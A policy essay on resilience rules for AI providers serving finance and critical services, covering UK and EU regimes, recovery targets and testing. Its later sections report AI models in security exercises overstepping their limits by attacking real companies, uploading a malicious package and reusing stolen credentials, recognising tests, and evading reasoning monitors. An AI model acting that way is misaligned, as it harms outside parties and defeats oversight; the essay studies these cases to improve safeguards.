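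A designated supplier must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* likens to the high-level principles that apply to regulated financial firms. The regulators also require it to set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each of its systemic services, whereas the two-hour recovery objective is the same for every FMI. A supplier with many kinds of customer can set a limit suited to each service, but the regulators then have to judge whether each limit is strict enough.

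The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names them as Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock provides investment management technology to other institutions through its Aladdin platform. The total is now nine, and the Treasury expects it to remain small.

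None of the nine is a company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, but Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which are among them, sell access to AI models through their clouds. Oversight covers only the systemic services that a designated company provides to the financial sector, so it might not cover those models. Even where regulators oversee the cloud service, they may learn a lot about its data centres but little about the model, and a model update can make fraud screening less accurate while the data centres run normally.

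Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The article also mentions an October 2025 cloud outage that affected numerous financial firms. The committee was milder after the July designations. Lewis Silkin reports that it welcomed them and said the government may need to designate specific AI firms as the financial sector uses them more.

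The Treasury could designate an AI provider without new legislation if the company met the test, which depends on how banks use its models. A provider whose model screens most of the country's payments would very likely qualify, while one whose product summarises meetings for every bank in London probably would not, since the banks could go without summaries for a week. Supervision costs both regulators and providers money, which is a reasonable argument for waiting until the evidence is clear. But the regime took three years to get from the act to its first designations, and firms may come to depend on a new model much faster than that, so regulators would do well to gather evidence about AI providers before they are sure they need it.

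The EU's regime is part of DORA. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, choose which suppliers it covers. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that they considered each supplier's systemic importance, its role in supporting critical or important functions, and how easily customers could replace it. One of the authorities then acts as the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand documents, inspect premises and make recommendations, and a supplier that refuses to cooperate with its inquiries faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover. The recommendations are not binding, but if the supplier ignores them, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of the service. The EU therefore relies partly on pressure from customers, while UK regulators can enforce their rules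 directly against the supplier.

In summer 2026, Linklaters reported that 19 suppliers had been designated under DORA. The authorities' first list, from November 2025, included cloud companies, telecoms operators, data vendors and consultancies, but no specialist AI developer.

A separate EU law, the AI Act of 2024, directly requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models and equipment against cyber attacks. It does not require them to restore service within a set time, so a provider could comply and still leave its customers without a model for two days.

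Like the 2016 guidance, the UK and EU regimes for suppliers address shared dependence, but they have their own legal bases, and the similarity does not show that they derive from the guidance. No known proposal for a general AI law names the guidance or the PFMI as its template.

### Beyond finance

An AI provider may serve hospitals, power companies and banks from the same data centres. Financial regulators can supervise only its services to finance, so a hospital that uses the same model benefits from their work only incidentally, if at all. Finance also depends on other sectors. CPMI-IOSCO suggest that FMIs prepare for a cyber attack that coincides with an outage in energy or telecommunications, but an FMI can do little about an AI failure that halts its electricity supplier.

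Other critical sectors already have resilience duties. In the UK, regulations from 2018 require operators of essential services in energy, transport, health and water to manage risks to their network and information systems, and telecoms companies have separate security duties under a 2021 act. Like the 2016 guidance, these laws put the main burden on the service's operator.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend regulation further down the supply chain. According to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, the bill would cover data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and designated "critical suppliers", and would expand the duty to report incidents. Many of its reforms would need secondary legislation before they took effect.

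In October 2026, the UK's minister for AI, Narayan, told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own products (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (systems that act on their own) and said the government would consider how the bill could better protect essential services.

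Within two weeks the government had tabled a new clause. In an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, require them to run their own tests, and sanction those that refuse. On Smith's reading, an AI developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre used its model. This would be the most direct way yet for the regulation of essential services outside finance to reach an AI provider. However, Smith is a critic of the clause, and ministers might not use the power as widely as its wording allows.

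Smith's objections apply to any scheme of this kind. Britain has no developer of general-purpose models and depends on American and Chinese models, so it has little bargaining power if a foreign company decides the UK market isn't worth the trouble. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Late access also weakens security, because defenders use the newest models to find flaws before attackers do. The article gives the example of a vulnerability that somebody used OpenAI's tools to find in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites.

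These are good reasons for caution about compulsory tests before release. They are weaker reasons to oppose a duty to keep a service running, because that duty begins once a hospital or power company relies on the model and need not delay a launch. A provider might still respond by refusing to serve critical sectors, particularly if they bring in little revenue. That would be inconvenient, but those sectors would at least know that nobody was prepared to guarantee the service.

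The EU's AI Act partly establishes a duty across sectors. It treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Companies that supply such systems must make them as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. The EU is phasing these duties in. They apply to the finished system, so they may not directly bind the company behind an underlying general-purpose model. The act sets no recovery time for either company.

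A single recovery time for all sectors would make little sense. The two-hour objective suits payment systems because obligations fall due on the same day. A hospital that uses AI to monitor patients may need a replacement within minutes, while a water company that uses it to answer letters can wait several days. It would be more workable to give the AI provider general duties to disclose its dependencies, report failures and test its recovery, and to let each sector's regulator decide how long services in that sector can be interrupted.

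Someone would then have to coordinate the regulators. Otherwise, a large AI provider could face separate inspections from finance, energy and health authorities in every country where it operates, leaving it less time to fix problems. Constantin Cotzias, European director of Bloomberg, which both the UK and the EU have designated, responded to the UK designation by saying that "a coherent global approach will be key", as Wraight reports.

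## What recovery, testing and threat-sharing would mean for an AI system

### A trustworthy system and a resilient service

A regulator has to define what counts as failure before it can require an AI service to recover within a set time. Most AI rules define failure differently from the 2016 guidance. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) contrasts two kinds of rule that financial firms face. Under trustworthiness rules such as the EU's AI Act, a firm has to show that an AI system is accurate, fair, documented and subject to human oversight. Under operational resilience rules, a firm assumes that its systems will fail and has to show that the services relying on them can continue. Shelby starts from UK and EU financial regulation rather than the guidance, but the operational resilience rules share the guidance's aim of keeping critical services running.

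A system can be trustworthy and still leave a firm badly exposed. Suppose a bank's fraud model is accurate and well documented, but only one company supplies it and the bank has dismissed the staff who used to check payments. If the supplier fails, the bank cannot process payments safely. Shelby adds that different departments tend to handle the two kinds of rule and rarely share a register, so the bank may not notice the gap.

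Resilience rules also miss silent degradation, in which an AI system keeps answering on time while its answers become less correct. Shelby gives the example of a credit model whose owner starts lending to a new type of customer. The model scores every application promptly, but its scores become less and less accurate for the new customers. Because the service never goes down, it doesn't breach a limit on hours of downtime.

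Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, had a similar problem in spring 2026. According to LeadDev, Anthropic reduced the tool's default reasoning effort on 4 March, introduced a bug on 26 March that made it discard its earlier reasoning mid-session, and on 16 April added an instruction that made its messages too short. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected different users at different times, so their complaints didn't match. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by the company's own staff. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause, and the tool kept answering users throughout.

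### Shelby's five steps

Shelby proposes that firms bring AI into the resilience work they already do. A firm first lists every AI component behind each important service, including components inside products it buys. It then classifies each one by how critical it is and how easily the service could do without it. A component is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model with acceptable effort, degradable if the service could fall back on staff or simple rules, and irreducible if neither is possible. This produces four tiers:

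| Tier | Component | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical and irreducible | Tell the board, get assurance from the provider, plan an exit and try to create an alternative |
| 2 | Critical, but degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without it and rehearse doing so |
| 3 | Less critical but irreducible | Monitor it and keep it from spreading into critical services |
| 4 | Less critical and substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

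In the third step, the firm extends its impact tolerance, the maximum disruption it will accept, to cover accuracy as well as downtime. It decides in advance how inaccurate a model may become before it counts as failed.

In the fourth step the firm tests its fallbacks. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if the firm has written it down but no longer has the people or skills to use it. A customer-service assistant belongs in Tier 2 while a staffed contact centre could take over its work, but moves towards Tier 1 as the firm cuts those staff. This can happen without any change to the firm's documents, so only an exercise will reveal it.

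Finally, the firm adds up its dependence on each provider, because a model that supports five minor tasks may be more important to the firm than any one of those tasks.

Shelby acknowledges several limitations. The tiers rest on judgement rather than measurement, and one firm cannot see how many others depend on the same model. The framework covers AI-enabled attacks only in outline, and Shelby developed it for the UK and Europe. The worked examples are stylised, so they show how to apply the method but not how well it performs. For most buyers of AI, the most serious limitation is probably the assumption that a firm can monitor a model for errors, which is much harder when a provider hosts the model and may change the version without notice.

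### When the clock starts

CPMI-IOSCO define a disruption as an event affecting an organisation's ability to perform its critical operations. On a literal reading, the two-hour recovery period starts when a model begins to give wrong answers, and it may end before anyone notices the errors. If the period starts only when staff switch the model off, a provider could supply wrong answers for a month, restart the model in ninety minutes and still meet the target.

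Payment systems can also produce wrong results, but these are easier to notice because banks know roughly what their balances should be and complain when the system shows something different. Someone who uses AI to assess a patient or a loan often has no second answer to compare with the AI's.

The best reply is to measure the stages of an incident separately. *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), suggests something similar. It lists, among possible measures of exposure, the time a firm needs to detect, contain, reverse or reconcile erroneous actions. AIUC has a commercial interest in the subject because it has its own AI assurance standard. Containing an error means stopping further harm, reversing it means undoing its effects, and reconciling it means correcting the records. A fixed time limit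 suits containment best, since staff can rehearse switching a model off. Detection time depends on the fault, so a regulator could require firms to test and report it but could hardly guarantee that it would stay within a limit.

### What a clean copy would contain

A provider can keep a clean copy of a model, just as an FMI can keep a clean copy of its ledger. The model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training, and the provider can check that nobody has altered the file.

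But the weights are only part of the service. AIUC's list of components also includes the model's standing instructions, the documents it consults, its memory, its tools and its permissions. The Claude Code changes were all in the product around the model, so reloading the weights would not have fixed any of them. A useful clean copy would have to record the whole configuration.

Even a complete copy helps only if a change to the model caused the fault. In Shelby's credit example, the customers changed and the model stayed the same, so an earlier copy would make the same mistakes. A fault may also date from training, in which case no clean copy ever existed. An FMI can work out the correct ledger from its participants' instructions, but there is no comparable record of how a model should behave.

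A more suitable goal is "trusted recovery", which the Dubai Financial Services Authority's 2026 research paper *Frontier and agentic AI* describes as restoring critical operations with confidence in the systems, data and records behind them. The paper is not regulatory guidance. For a model, that confidence could come from testing the restored service on cases with known answers before anyone relies on it. Providers can help by keeping old versions available and letting customers choose when to move. This option needs a time limit because an old version may still contain a security flaw that the update fixed.

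### Whether a second provider is an independent backup

A backup model from a second provider resembles a non-similar facility, a technically different backup system that some FMIs consider. Its weights are different, so damage to the first model's file should not affect it. But DFSA warns that different suppliers may still rely on the same infrastructure and identity services.

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, assistants from three competing companies, had outages within roughly the same three-hour period. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) reports that none of the companies gave a clear cause. The article, on a small site critical of AI, points to the few cloud and content-delivery companies that such services share. It also notes that users leaving one failed service may have overloaded the next, and that one Claude model kept working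 while another returned errors. The episode doesn't prove that the services share a fault, but a hospital planning to switch between them would have faced disruption whether or not they do.

If two providers sell access to the same model, the second is hardly a backup. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, show mathematically that the risk from a shared model has a minimum that does not fall as more users join. For example, suppose each model fails on one day in a hundred. Three hospitals using separate models that fail independently would all lose service together on one day in a million. If they shared one model, they would all lose service on one day in a hundred, and adding a fourth hospital would not change that. Nagaraj and Lee also find that using different models helps limit the spread of an attack, provided that the attack does not work on all of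 them. They work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, and their numbers are illustrative.

The most convincing non-similar facility for an AI model is therefore one that doesn't use AI, such as trained staff with a paper protocol or a set of fixed rules. It will usually be slower, and it has to pass Shelby's test of being real.

### Six hours of faulty triage

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a hosted model to decide how urgently each arriving patient needs care, and 50 patients arrive every hour. At 09:00 an attacker alters the model, which keeps answering at its usual speed. At 15:00 a doctor notices that several very ill patients have received low urgency ratings, and staff switch the model off at once.

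By then the model has rated 300 patients. Suppose it got 12 of those ratings (4%) wrong. Nobody knows which 12, so clinicians have to review all 300. The review takes 25 hours of clinical time at five minutes per patient, while another 50 patients an hour need triage by hand.

A two-hour outage starting at 09:00 would have affected 100 patients. Staff would have known immediately and rated those patients by hand, perhaps slowly. Some patients might have suffered from the wait, but once the model returned, staff would have had a queue to clear and no hidden errors to find. A recovery target based on downtime would treat the outage as the worse event.

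The hospital could run the 300 records through a sound version of the model, much as an FMI replays its transactions. This would help clinicians decide whom to call first, but it would not undo the delay in treatment. A patient whom the hospital sent home at 09:30 has gone more than five hours without it, and the damage may be permanent. Replaying a payment ledger, by contrast, restores the balances, and an institution can often compensate for a late or mistaken payment with money.

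Faster detection would reduce the harm considerably. The number of decisions to review is:

decisions per hour × (hours to detect + hours to contain)

If the hospital tested the model every 30 minutes and needed 10 minutes to switch it off, at most about 33 patients would receive ratings from the faulty model, provided that the first test caught the fault. Shelby recommends such checks, using "canary sets" of cases with known answers. If the fault affects a random 4% of cases, and a healthy model would get every test case right, a set of 20 cases will miss the fault 44% of the time and a set of 100 about 2% of the time. Even the larger set could miss a fault that affects only one rare condition.

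Nagaraj and Lee argue that detection and reversal cannot substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. Their proof assumes that no review can intercept the harmful action. A hospital can add such a review by having a nurse confirm every decision to send a patient home, but the check only works if the nurse has time to disagree with the model.

### Testing something that varies

An AI model may answer identical inputs differently, so one successful test is weak evidence about the next attempt. A settlement system, by contrast, should treat the same valid instruction the same way every time. If a red team breaks in through a weak password, the operator can change the password and ask the team to try again.

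Anthropic has published a good example from 2026, when it discovered that some of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises that should have had no internet connection. One unreleased research model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the record of that run, the model continued the attack in most cases, so the original run alone had made it look safer than it was.

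Testers have to measure how often a model fails. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A model that fails in 30% of runs will pass three independent tests in a row about a third of the time. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently, a problem that IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* discusses.

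Choosing the scenarios is also difficult. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. The guidance's call for extreme but plausible scenarios applies here unchanged, but testers still have to devise them.

Tests of powerful models can also cause harm. In August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, reported that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its security tests. AISI paused its riskiest tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it resumed most of its work after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests.

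These difficulties are much smaller when a firm tests the whole service instead of the model alone. A hospital can switch the model off for an hour on a quiet day and see whether staff cope. It can also insert wrong ratings into a training exercise and time how long staff take to notice. Neither test depends on the model behaving consistently.

The hospital should also repeat the relevant tests when the system changes. AIUC suggests a targeted reassessment after a new model version, different instructions, added tools or wider permissions. For a hosted model, the hospital relies on the provider to announce the change.

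### What users and providers would have to tell each other

The information-sharing that CPMI-IOSCO ask for mostly concerns attackers. With AI, ordinary product updates matter as much, and warnings have to travel in both directions. A minimum exchange might look like this:

| Event | Provider tells users | Users tell provider |
|---|---|---|
| Planned change | What will change, when, and how long the old version will remain available | Which critical services use the model and how long retesting takes |
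| Suspected fault | Which versions and times it affects, and whether answers are late or wrong | Examples of errors, with the time, version and settings |
| Attack | How it works, whom it may affect and what to switch off | Suspicious inputs and any unauthorised actions by the model |

Early notices can fall well short of this. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) named three affected interfaces and said the company was investigating "a potential issue". Eight minutes later, the page still did not say whether answers were slow, missing or wrong. A hospital needs to know quickly whether to stop trusting the answers. A provider could tell it that before knowing the cause, which it could not fairly be expected to diagnose so soon.

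Shared categories would make reports easier to combine. AIUC proposes recording the source and type of each failure, its consequences, how and when someone detected it, the configuration involved and the control that limited the loss. If Claude Code's users had reported their settings and times this way, Anthropic might have separated the three overlapping problems sooner.

Providers have reasons to withhold details that can help attackers and competitors, and hospitals cannot simply send patient records to a software company. Settling the terms of sharing before an incident, as the guidance advises, would solve part of this problem. A hospital could also reproduce the fault with an invented patient and send that case instead.

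Reports should describe what a model did rather than rely on the model's own explanation. AIUC recommends keeping records of inputs, outputs, tool use, permissions and human approvals, because a model's displayed reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Anthropic reports that some of its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident in a trial because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

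### The risks an AI provider poses to others

CPMI-IOSCO expect an FMI to manage both the risks it bears and the risks it poses to its ecosystem. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows why an AI provider might need a similar duty even before it sells a model.

In these exercises a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of live data. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it stopped.

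Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, which contained the attack but did not undo its effects on the 15 real systems that had already run the package. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure.

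The guidance's rule for outsourced services suits the relationship between Anthropic and its testing partner. Anthropic needed the partner's environment to be as secure as its own, and it now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards. But the rule works through contracts, so it is less suited to victims such as the security company, which had no part in the exercise and which Mythos 5 had not targeted. A duty on AI providers would therefore have to cover harm to parties outside those contracts.

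Anthropic's reply is partly that these conditions were unusual, because the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards of its public products. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It has also added protections, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. In later trials, the company's live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Anthropic was testing its own defences against incidents it already knew about, so the independent investigation it has agreed with METR, an AI evaluation organisation, should carry more weight.

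Anthropic also had to correct its first explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model faults. In September it concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A reporting duty should allow for such corrections, since a provider that fears punishment for an early mistake will wait to report until it is certain.

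The timeline suggests that a provider's duty should be strictest for detecting incidents. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and stopped all its cyber tests that day. It found the three cases on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest case dated from April, but nobody had looked for such cases until July, and the two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed nothing. The first search missed a fourth case, from January, which was found at least six months after it happened.
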